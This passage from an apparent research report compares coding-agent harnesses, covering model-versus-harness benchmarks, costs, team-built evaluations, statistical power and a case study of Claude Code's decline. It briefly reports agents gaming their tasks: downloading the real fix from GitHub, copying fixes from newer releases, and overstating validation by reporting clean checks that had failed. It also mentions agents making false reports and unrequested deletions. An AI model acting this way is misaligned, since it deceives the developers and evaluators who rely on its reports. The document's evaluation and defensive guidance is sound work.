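| Closed harness | Claude Code with Claude, Antigravity CLI with Gemini | Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Open-source harness | Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenCode with Claude | OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, pi with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

### Which harnesses are open

OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, and Google publishes the code for Gemini CLI. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, list both as open source and Claude Code as closed. Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source on March 31, 2026, by shipping version 2.1.88 with a file containing 512,000 readable lines of it, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026). Copies spread within hours, but the leak didn't give anyone permission to modify or redistribute the code.

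An agent's open-source licence doesn't guarantee access to a model. Gemini CLI has an Apache 2.0 licence but works only with Gemini models, and Google cut off personal accounts in June. Paid API keys kept working, according to conniewang's *Gemini CLI 遷移* (2026). Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* found that a free API key still worked in October, though one task used up the daily allowance for the Flash model. Google's replacement, Antigravity CLI, is closed-source.

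The most widely used open-source agent from outside the labs is OpenCode, made by Anomaly. It works with more than 75 model providers and with models on the user's own machine. The company's own page, *The open source AI coding agent*, reports 16 million developers using it each month. Brethof AI's *OpenCode review* tested version 2 in October and found that versions 1 and 2 were both available. The standard install command still installed version 1, and version 2 lacked some features advertised on the homepage. A study of OpenCode may therefore describe a different version from the one a developer installs.

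Cline works inside the editor VS Code, and individuals pay only for the model. OpenHands runs on a team's own servers and can take a change from plan to finished code, according to OpenAlternative's *OpenHands*. Its basic version is free, and a team version costs $500 a month for up to ten users. These prices come from VibeTested's *Best open-source coding agent* (2026), which ranks Cline first on features and price, though VibeTested has not yet tested the agents. A fourth agent, pi, is deliberately minimal and offers features such as sub-agents as optional extensions.

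### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If Claude Code with Opus 5.5 fixes more bugs than OpenCode with GLM-5.3, either the model or the harness could be responsible. To find out, a researcher has to run the same model in both harnesses on the same tasks, and repeat each combination to see how much the results vary between runs. Running several models in one harness then shows how much the model matters.

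Baltes and Treude examined 325 experiments with coding agents in 146 peer-reviewed papers, using AI models for most of the reading. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their settings, 35 never changed the harness without also changing something else. The papers gave the exact version of every harness for only 15 of the 325 experiments.

A fair comparison of harnesses requires the same reasoning effort as well as the same model. When *Skill Roulette* (2026) set up its comparison in October, Claude Code's default effort for Sonnet 5.5 was medium, while Codex's default for GPT-6.1 Sol was low. The paper gave each model the same effort in every harness. Evaluators can't always do this, because some agents set or change the effort themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page.

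A harness's score also depends on how it is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own early runs, agents with internet access downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

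### Six agents on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the flight-delay task to compare agents and measure run-to-run variation. In the first of three studies, they ran Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, pi, OpenClaw and Hermes on six hosted open-weight models, three times per pairing. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst agents was about the same as the gap between one agent's best and worst runs. On the other two, a single agent that had used little of its computing budget caused the gap.

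They then ran pi, OpenCode and Hermes 52 times each on two models, and later 52 times each on a third, larger one. The table gives the average score of the runs that followed the task's data rules. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The starting program scored 0.7148.

| Agent | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
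|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 | 0.7513 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 | 0.7446 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 | 0.7455 |

The agent pi scored lowest on GLM-5.3 Flash but highest on the other two models. Its average rose by 0.0152 from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3, more than twice the gain of either other agent. But identical runs typically varied by about 0.01, and when the researchers tested the same programs on flights from a later year, pi's extra gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

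These results don't show whether lab agents do better, because the 52-run studies left out Claude Code and Codex. The studies used pi, OpenCode and Hermes because those agents had the highest averages on half of the models in the first study. Those averages are weak evidence that open-source agents aren't worse, and three runs per pairing are far too few to rank six agents.

### Success rates with the model held fixed

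Liu and Han have made the best comparison so far of a closed harness with open-source ones. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness that gives the model a shell and little else. They repeated runs to compare the effect of changing the harness with the variation between runs of the same harness. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is from a separate run.

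| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

On these 45 tasks, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 tasks in every harness, while Qwen3.6 never solved more than 15. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

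A larger set of easier tasks gave a similar result. Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's lead of about two points wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Some pairings of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the larger set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. Much of the gap probably comes from how the harnesses handle responses that reach the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit raised OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, OpenCode did best on the hard tasks.

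These results may understate the effect of the harness. Solutions to SWE-bench Verified have leaked into training data, and a model that has memorized a fix is likely to pass in any harness. To avoid this, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the labs' developer kits with deepagents, an open-source harness, on 80 tasks from a private set. The labs' kits showed no clear average advantage with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but a comparison on 80 tasks could easily miss a real gap of five points.

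Arjmandi also found that 22 of 81 runs that reached the time limit had already produced a passing patch. The agents hadn't ended those runs, so a developer would still have been waiting.

### A leaderboard with separate columns

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists agent and model separately, so readers can compare different agents running the same model. Terminus 2, the benchmark's own open-source harness, serves as a common baseline.

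| Model | Lab's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The lab's harness scores higher in five of six pairs, and its average lead across all six is 1.4 points. If the harness made no difference, one side or the other would still lead in at least five of the six pairs about 22% of the time. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, so only the three Claude rows compare a closed harness with an open one. Claude Code leads in all three, by an average of 3.5 points, which suggests a small real advantage on terminal work.

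Repairing a benchmark can reverse one agent's lead over another. Snorkel AI reports that, with Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 was 4.9 points ahead of Claude Code on version 2.0 of the benchmark. After the maintainers fixed faulty tasks for version 2.1, Claude Code was 6.3 points ahead.

A model and an agent can work badly together when neither maker designed the pairing. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that, on 26 tasks involving images and other media, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 28 in Codex and 61 in Claude Code, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 71 in Codex and 53 in Claude Code. The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable with only 26 tasks, but gaps this large are a good reason to test a new pairing before adopting it.

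The harness also matters more when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), the large gain from better context handling came with a window of only 20,480 tokens. Liu and Han measured Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens, which would fill about four-fifths of that window before the task began. Lewis's method also helped three other models without retuning. Windows this small mainly concern people who run small models on their own machines.

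### Cost and time

Harnesses differ more in cost than in success, although the gap depends on the model. In Liu and Han's tests on the hard tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 42 cents per task in Claude Code and 39 cents in both open-source harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

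Claude Code sends more text with every step than OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent, whose standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 7,000 and 800 tokens respectively. A harness that sends less text per step doesn't always use fewer tokens overall, because it may need more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three.

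*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found a wider gap between Claude Code and pi. With the same models, tasks and prompts, Claude Code took 2 to 7 times as many turns and cost 5 to 30 times as much per success, at similar success rates. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% for pi. Some of the extra testing may catch mistakes that the study's success measure missed, but it still adds to the developer's bill.

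The most extreme cost difference came from caching. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that their task cost $1.86 per run in Claude Code and $0.08 in pi, using DeepSeek V4 Flash through the same hosting service. The service reused earlier computation for 97–98% of pi's input but only 2–11% of Claude Code's. With pi's caching rate, Claude Code would have cost $0.20. Claude Code's caching worked normally with the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same service. A team that pairs Claude Code with another company's model should check on the first day how much of its input is cached.

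Open-source agents also differ from one another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands developer kit on 50 terminal tasks, using two models. According to Liu and Han's summary, success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

There is little evidence on speed. Liu and Han mention that Claude Code's steps took about twice as long as usual with Qwen models on their own servers, again because of caching. No repeated comparison seems to have measured the speed of a current flagship model in both closed and open harnesses. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* shows that its July index compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. In November, the Artificial Analysis page marked its harness comparison "Coming soon". The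 planned version uses GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, so it won't show how Claude Code and OpenCode compare on the newest Claude.

### Columbia's comparison of five tools

In November 2025, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied how coding agents fail, which success rates don't show. The researchers built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit, giving instructions in ordinary language, extending each application step by step, and recording everything that went wrong. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, from misplaced buttons and duplicated code to security holes, and marked which patterns they saw in each tool.

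They single out three patterns. The first is hidden errors. In a journal app, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for an AI service, so the button for summarizing an entry couldn't work, and the app displayed "Today was a good day…" regardless of what the user had written. The second is wrong business rules. A shop wanted 10% off any order above $40, but the agent took 10% off individual items above $40. A customer with three $20 items would pay $60 instead of $54, and the app wouldn't crash. The third is losing track of a growing codebase, for example by updating one component but not another that depends on it.

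The study can't rank the tools. A mark shows that a pattern occurred at least once, not how often, and about 15 applications across five tools leave little room for repeated runs. The researchers both built the applications and judged the failures. Claude and Cline both ran Sonnet 4.5, so a larger study could have compared a lab's agent with an open-source one on the same model. The tools have also changed a lot in a year, but the three main patterns are still a useful list of things to check in any agent's work.

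No good comparison covers the failures developers complain about most, such as broken constraints, false reports and unrequested deletions. The fixed-model studies score finished tasks, and the large study of real sessions often couldn't identify which agent was used. Liu and Han, Arjmandi, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also left out Cline and OpenHands. The catalogue of 3,864 bugs covers only lab agents, so it can't show whether other open-source agents break more often.

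### What open code gives a developer

Anyone can read an open-source harness, which helps most when somebody already has a symptom to trace. An outside developer traced a Codex slowdown that OpenAI had missed to the public code, though only after about 100 days. The leaked version of Claude Code probably included the bug that discarded the model's reasoning, since that version came out five days after the bug began. Thousands of copies circulated, yet no outsider appears to have found the bug before Anthropic did.

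Teams can pin the version of a closed agent as well as an open-source one. This keeps the harness, including its built-in prompts, retry rules and other defaults, the same until the team decides to update. *AgenticVBench* (2026) pinned the versions of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and two other agents in its test setup.

An old version of an agent seems to solve nearly as many tasks as a new one. Liu and Han ran a year-old release of Claude Code with Opus 5, and it came within one task of the current release on the 45 hard tasks. Baltes and Treude cite a study of 35 releases of the open-source agent Qwen Code, in which tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 with no gain in solved tasks. But old versions lack newer security fixes. Claude Code's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for a flaw that could let the agent read or write files outside the folder the user had approved.

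Open-source agents give more protection against unannounced prompt changes, because a developer can compare two versions of the code line by line. Anthropic publishes release notes for Claude Code, but outsiders can't check from the source that the notes are complete. Outsiders can still record what Claude Code sends to the model. Codex is only partly transparent, because OpenAI's server adds some of the prompt.

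An open-source agent would also have avoided the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, but not the server faults of August 2025. Even if developers pin the harness to one version, the provider can change the hardware, software and safeguards it uses to run the model.

Being able to switch providers helps during an outage or after a bad model update, but it adds combinations to test. OpenCode advertises Zen, a selection of models it has tested, as a remedy for "inconsistent performance and quality across providers". No small company can test 75 providers thoroughly, and the cut-off responses with Qwen3.8-27B are the sort of fault that limited testing misses.

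### Drawbacks outside the labs

According to Brethof AI, OpenCode by default edits files and runs commands in the project without asking, and asks only about files that hold secrets and folders outside the project. Users have to add stricter rules themselves. Given the deletions described earlier, professionals should change these defaults first.

OpenCode also has bugs. The blog post *Stop Using OpenCode* reports that OpenCode rereads the project's standing instructions on every turn, so a developer who adds a note for the next session forces the model to process the whole conversation again. That could take ten minutes on the blogger's computer. The post is a polemic and describes a single version from when OpenCode had 161,000 GitHub stars (it now has 195,000), so later releases may have fixed some of this. Lynch's complaints about slow, one-at-a-time work also applied to OpenCode.

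Another common worry is that a lab trains its models to work best in its own harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. In their own tests, Liu and Han found little sign of this in commercial models. Opus 5.5 did as well in OpenCode as in Claude Code on the hard tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of 45 in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three.

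Subscriptions may matter more to an individual developer than any of these differences. OpenCode's homepage offers logins with ChatGPT Plus, ChatGPT Pro and GitHub Copilot accounts but lists no login for Claude subscribers. Anthropic's terms determine whether a Claude plan covers use in another company's agent, and a developer should check them before building a workflow around it. The alternative is to pay per token. Opus 5.5 in OpenCode cost 39 cents per task on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so $100 pays for about 250 tasks at that rate. A heavy user of a subscription could easily do more than that in a month.

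A team that wants to control every layer has to run an open-weight model on its own servers, in a pinned harness. It can then fix the weights and the serving software too, so no provider can change the model. Runs with identical settings will still differ, and the team becomes responsible for outages. It may also have to accept a weaker model. Qwen3.8-27B, which Liu and Han ran on their own servers, solved between 14 and 20 of the 45 hard tasks, about half as many as Opus 5.5.

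## How teams test agents on their own work

Public benchmarks can narrow a team's choice of agents, but their tasks come from other people's code. Superconductor, a software company whose developers use both Claude Code and Codex, has a Ruby on Rails codebase with several unusual conventions, while SWE-bench is all Python. As Superconductor's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6* explains, the company built its own benchmark in February 2026 from changes it had already merged. The usual procedure has six steps:

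1. Pick past merged changes and write a request for each.
2. Give the agent the code as it stood before the change, and hide the tests and the solution.
3. Fix the model, the harness version, the reasoning effort and the prompts.
4. Run each task several times.
5. Grade each result with the tests, then review the change itself.
6. Compare configurations on the same tasks.

### Turning merged changes into tasks

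A merged change supplies the starting code, a solution that a colleague accepted and, usually, some tests, but often no written request. Superconductor had an AI model infer the specification from each finished change. This saves time, but the specification can omit a requirement that the tests check. Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue omitted such a requirement. In one pylint task, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue. Before using a task, a team should confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original change. Someone who didn't write the change should then judge whether the request gives enough information to complete the task.

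A team's test requests should also read like the messages its developers type. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 86.8% of real user requests are casual, whereas 84.8% of the prompts in SWE-bench Verified are formal. If the original ticket or chat message still exists, it's probably a better test prompt than a rewritten version.

Superconductor chose changes that it considered great engineering work, which probably left out many dull upgrades and vaguely specified fixes. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, used a better method to build a benchmark for Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. They interviewed programmers about work they had done that day or the day before, and gave more weight to recent activities. They then added tasks based on anonymized summaries of real sessions to cover common kinds of work that the interviews had missed. A team without time for interviews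 could take every tenth merged change from the last few months and drop only those it can't test.

The agent must not be able to look up the answer. The team should remove later commits from the version history, keep the tests outside the agent's environment and restrict internet access. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* reports that agents on one benchmark had copied fixes from newer releases of the same software packages, and five tasks no longer count towards the score. The same can happen when a company tests agents on packages it publishes.

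The scoring program should run in a fresh environment after the agent has stopped, so that the agent's changes to its own copy of the tests can't affect the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) extends this to a series of specifications. The agent receives 20 of them one at a time for a single codebase, and after each submission a fresh verifier runs the hidden tests for every specification so far. The agent gets the next specification even if it failed the last one. This measures how well an agent copes with its own earlier mistakes, which separate tasks can't measure.

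### Fixing the set-up and repeating runs

Harnesses change so fast that a comparison lasting a week can cover several versions. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and one of them could update itself without the user doing anything. A team should turn off automatic updates during a test and record the harness version, the exact model name, the effort setting, the standing instructions and the machine's memory limits.

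The same researchers tested 35 successive releases of the agent Qwen Code with the model held fixed. Every drop in quality they describe came in a release that had passed the project's own automated checks. Drops coincided most often with changes to context management and to the code that calls the model, while changes to security features and extensions were mostly harmless. These associations come from one agent and 50 tasks, but they are a reason to rerun a suite before the whole team installs an update whose release notes mention context management or model calls.

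Keeping the prompt fixed makes an experiment repeatable but tests only one wording of the request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore recommends also testing other wordings if the conclusion could depend on them. It cites a study of 53 mostly simple language tasks in which formatting changes that kept the meaning produced a median accuracy spread of 7.5 points. The spread for coding agents may be quite different.

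One run per task isn't enough to compare two agent configurations, as a test by Jarmak shows. Jarmak wrote CodeProbe, a tool that builds tasks from a project's merged pull requests. On one family of five tasks, one configuration beat another by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. It led by 0.300 on a single task, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the entire lead. When Jarmak ran every task three times per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero. Both configurations scored 0.800 on the decisive task in every repeat, so the first lead had come from one unusually low score.

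Three runs per task is common. *RealSWE* uses three and counts a task as solved if at least two succeed. That rule is convenient for statistical tests, but it hides unreliability. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass 97% of the time. A team that stores the outcome of every run can still calculate pass^k later.

### Reviewing the change as well as the tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests (METR, 2026). The maintainers would not have merged many of the ones that passed the tests. When they asked for changes, they gave one main reason: the core function failed, the patch broke other code, or the code quality was poor. A team can use the same three labels to review agents' changes to its own code. Reviewers shouldn't know which agent wrote which change,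 and it helps to mix in some of the original human changes without labelling them. If reviewers also reject half of the human changes, a 50% rejection rate for the agent doesn't show that its changes are worse.

Writing strict criteria takes a lot of work. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, defining what would make a change acceptable in their own projects. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. At 40 hours each, 30 tasks would take one person 30 weeks. A team could more realistically ask whoever reviewed the original change to write three or four conditions that would have blocked it, such as altering a public function or adding a new dependency.

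Superconductor had three AI models grade the results instead of people. That makes repeated grading affordable, but the graders need checking as well.

### Grading the trajectory with AgentLens

AgentLens, released in July 2026, grades the trajectory of an agent's run as well as whether it passes or fails. It has 16 Java tasks, and another language model plays the user. Each task runs once with a relaxed user who speaks up only when something has clearly gone wrong, and once with a mildly rude user who may tease the agent but never misleads it. That gives 32 combinations of task and user, which Podivilov and colleagues call scenario-persona points.

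Formal checks run the project's tests, look for required text, or confirm that the agent changed the right files and no others. A trajectory passes only if it passes every check. GPT-5.4 then reads the full trajectory and scores the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable pitfalls such as loops, tool use, and how pleasant the agent was to work with. It writes a review for each score, citing the parts of the trajectory that support it. The overall quality index is the average of the five scores and the formal pass rate.

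The reviews reveal failures that the checks miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the formal checks on 23 of 32 points, but its end result was judged fit for purpose in only 11 reviews. In 13 reviews, the agent was found to have overstated its validation, for instance by reporting clean checks after some had failed. The reviews can also show that a low score has a cause outside the model. Kimi K2.6 ranked last, mostly because of malformed tool calls, which Podivilov and colleagues trace to a parsing fault at the service that supplied the model.

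To measure run-to-run variation, they put a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, through all 32 points five times.

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Across five runs, the agent passed 15 of the 32 points every time (47%), failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, so it passed 97% of the points at least once. Its average pass rate was 72.5%. The quality index looked much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.9 on a 100-point scale, because the judge's scores varied less than the pass rate did. Based on the counts in the table, two runs with the same setup would typically differ by about two points, or 6 percentage points in the pass rate. A suite this small is therefore poor at measuring modest improvements. It is more useful for finding tasks on which an agent is erratic, since a developer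 can compare a successful trajectory with a failed one to see where they diverged.

A model used as a judge can favour agents that run on models from its own family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between agents running those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18%, each favoured the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each favoured the agent from the other family. Pleasantness, the most subjective score, accounted for 11 of the 29 self-favouring cases and none of the opposite ones. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias matters mainly when two agents are close. A team can reduce the bias by using a judge from a company whose models it isn't comparing. The published AgentLens ranking didn't do this, since GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.5 along with the rest.

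The ranking has other limits. With Opus 4.7, Explyt's own agent scored 81.5 and Claude Code 76.2, although both passed 26 of 32 points. The entire gap came from the AI judge. Podivilov and colleagues have not yet published a study of how often the judge agrees with human reviewers. The two agents also used different effort settings. A single run of the suite with Opus 4.7 can cost more than $100.

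### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes 75% of a team's tasks, and an update lowers that to 72%. If the team tests each version on separate, independent runs, the number it needs per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.1875+0.2016)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}400$$

As in the earlier formula, 1.96 stands for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many runs. At $2 to $3 per run, 3,400 runs for each version cost $6,800 to $10,200 per version.

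Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this a lot. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, carry no information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about videos. Only the disagreements count. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of the tasks and the true fall is $\delta$, the number of tasks is about

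$$n = \frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose that on 9% of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on another 6% only the new one does. The success rate still falls by 3 points, and $d$ is 15%, so the comparison needs about 1,300 tasks, each run once per version. A $d$ of 15% is realistic, because Liu and Han saw 13% of outcomes change when they repeated a run with nothing changed. If the two versions ran on unrelated tasks, their results would differ 39% of the time. Pairing reduces the disagreement because a task that is easy for one version is usually easy for the other.

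The table gives the same calculation for larger falls from 75%. The figures in the right-hand column apply when the old version fails and the new one succeeds on 6% of all tasks, whatever the size of the fall.

| Size of the fall | Independent runs per version | Shared tasks, one run per version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,400 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 525 |
| 10 points | 325 | 165 |
| 20 points | 85 | 55 |

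Few teams have 1,300 suitable tasks, and a small suite can't confirm small differences between versions. The standard paired test, McNemar's, uses only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails, and calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided would be by chance. If all $m$ of these tasks favour the same version, the probability is $2(1/2)^m$. Five such tasks give 6.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and six give 3.1%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that the smallest gap the test can confirm on $n$ tasks is therefore $6/n$. That is 20 points on 30 tasks and 12.5 points on 48, and only if every disagreement favours the same version. With the mixed disagreements seen in practice, the true gap must be 20.7 points for a 48-task suite to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

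Adding tasks to a comparison helps more than repeating them, as it does when measuring a single agent's score. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared two ways of giving models feedback on code, with 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks. The differences between the two methods were so similar across repeats of the same task that the 468 pairs gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure. Once a team has a few runs of every task, it should probably spend the rest of its budget on new tasks.

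Comparing many configurations also makes false alarms more likely. Five configurations make ten pairs, and if there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% threshold would be 40%. *RealSWE* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the suite can't detect a difference of that size, the team should treat the result as inconclusive.

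A fall in an agent's success rate can waste a lot of time even when it is too small for a team to detect. Under the earlier estimate, if a missed failure causes 10 hours of damage, a 3-point fall wastes about nine minutes per task. A developer who hands an agent forty tasks a week would lose almost six hours. Only a provider or a very large customer has enough runs to detect a fall that small.

### Daily checks and public trackers

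Explyt runs AgentLens automatically every night and every week. The pipeline compares the newest version of its agent with an earlier reference run and notifies the maintainers if a score drops significantly. In one weekly run, two simultaneous tool calls interfered with each other and crashed. The final answers looked almost normal, but the AI judge had the full trajectory and cited the crash in its review. Daily checks suit faults like this because one clear error message is enough to start an investigation.

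Public trackers watch for gradual declines in the pass rate, which are harder to detect. MarginLab's tracker runs 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day directly in Claude Code, without a custom harness, to measure what users get. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the score is statistically significant if it reaches 13.8 points on one day's 50 runs, 4.8 points over a week's 350 or 2.3 points over a month's 1,400. The true pass rate would have to fall further, by about 20 points, for the tracker to have an 80% chance of flagging the decline on a given day.

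The tracker's maker wrote on Hacker News that the daily figures are "not super useful" and that the weekly ones are more sensitive. At API prices, 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150. In a Hacker News discussion of an apparent drop in the tracker's score, a co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That is at least 1,500 runs, which would cost at least $3,000 a day at $2 a run, the low end of the price range.

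In the same discussion, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a fault entered the harness on January 26, 2026 and that Anthropic removed it on January 28. The tracker would have made only about 100 to 150 runs in that time, too few to tell whether the fault caused the drop it showed. The alarm still led Anthropic to tell users about the fault.

MarginLab's tracker did worse in spring. On April 6, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue* answered complaints about Claude Code by pointing out that the tracker showed no problem. Two of the faults that Anthropic later confirmed were active that day. One was a bug that discarded reasoning after an hour of inactivity, so a benchmark run without a break wouldn't trigger it. The other, a lower default effort, could have reduced scores by a few points without crossing the tracker's threshold. Even with an exactly known baseline,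 50 runs a day would take more than a month to reliably detect a 3-point fall.

An apparent decline on another tracker could be noise. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's pass rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to 52% on the day of writing. Brown calls this a real decline, but the 52% is one day's result, and Brown advises readers not to trust a single bad day. If the tracker ran 50 tasks a day, a drop from a 65% baseline would have to reach 13.2 points to be statistically significant, and this one was about 13. Daily checks over 95 days, each with a 2.5% chance of a false drop, would also be expected to produce two or three false drops. Brown sells access to competing models, though the tracker is free.

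### Stella Laurenzo's analysis of session logs

A team that has used an agent for months can check its own records for a decline in the agent's performance without running new tests. Stella Laurenzo of AMD, who leads a team of compiler engineers, published the best-known analysis of this kind on April 2, 2026. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* summarizes the data, which covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls from January to early April. Claude Opus 4.6, the model suspected of getting worse, carried out the analysis.

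The main finding was that the agent read far fewer files before changing one. The table lists this alongside the changes Anthropic has acknowledged.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Changes to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 30 to Feb 12 | 6.6 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking, Feb 9 |
| Feb 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | Medium effort by default, March 4 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | Medium effort still the default |

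Other measures moved in the same direction. The share of changes in which the agent rewrote a whole file, instead of editing part of it, rose from 4.9% to 11.1%. Laurenzo's colleague Ben Vanik had written a script that stopped the agent from quitting early when it produced phrases such as "good stopping point". The script never fired before March 8, then fired 173 times in 17 days. (The zero is informative only if the script was already running.)

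Laurenzo concluded that the model was reasoning less. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning in March, so Laurenzo estimated its length from another field in the logs. The two had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 cases where both were available. By that estimate, reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February. After the change, reasoning length also varied more with the time of day, which Laurenzo took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when the servers were busy.

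Boris Cherny replied on April 6 that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface, and that an analysis of local logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny attributed the lower reasoning estimate to adaptive thinking and the medium effort default. This answered part of the case but didn't explain the reads per edit, because the logs record each tool call whether or not the reasoning is visible. Users objected that they had seen the same decline on high effort. Cherny later acknowledged on Hacker News that adaptive thinking allocated too little reasoning to some turns, and that turns with made-up answers had contained none.

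Anthropic confirmed in its April 23 postmortem that Claude Code had become worse, but the postmortem supports only part of Laurenzo's account. The steepest fall in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.8, came mostly before the first of the three faults began. The second fault began on March 26, after the last period in the table, so it can't have caused the decline shown there. Only the lower effort default fits the dates, and it could explain only the further fall from 2.8 to 2.0. Even that is uncertain, because a Hacker News user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, said the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. The postmortem contains no evidence of rationing by server load, and Anthropic found no fault in the servers.

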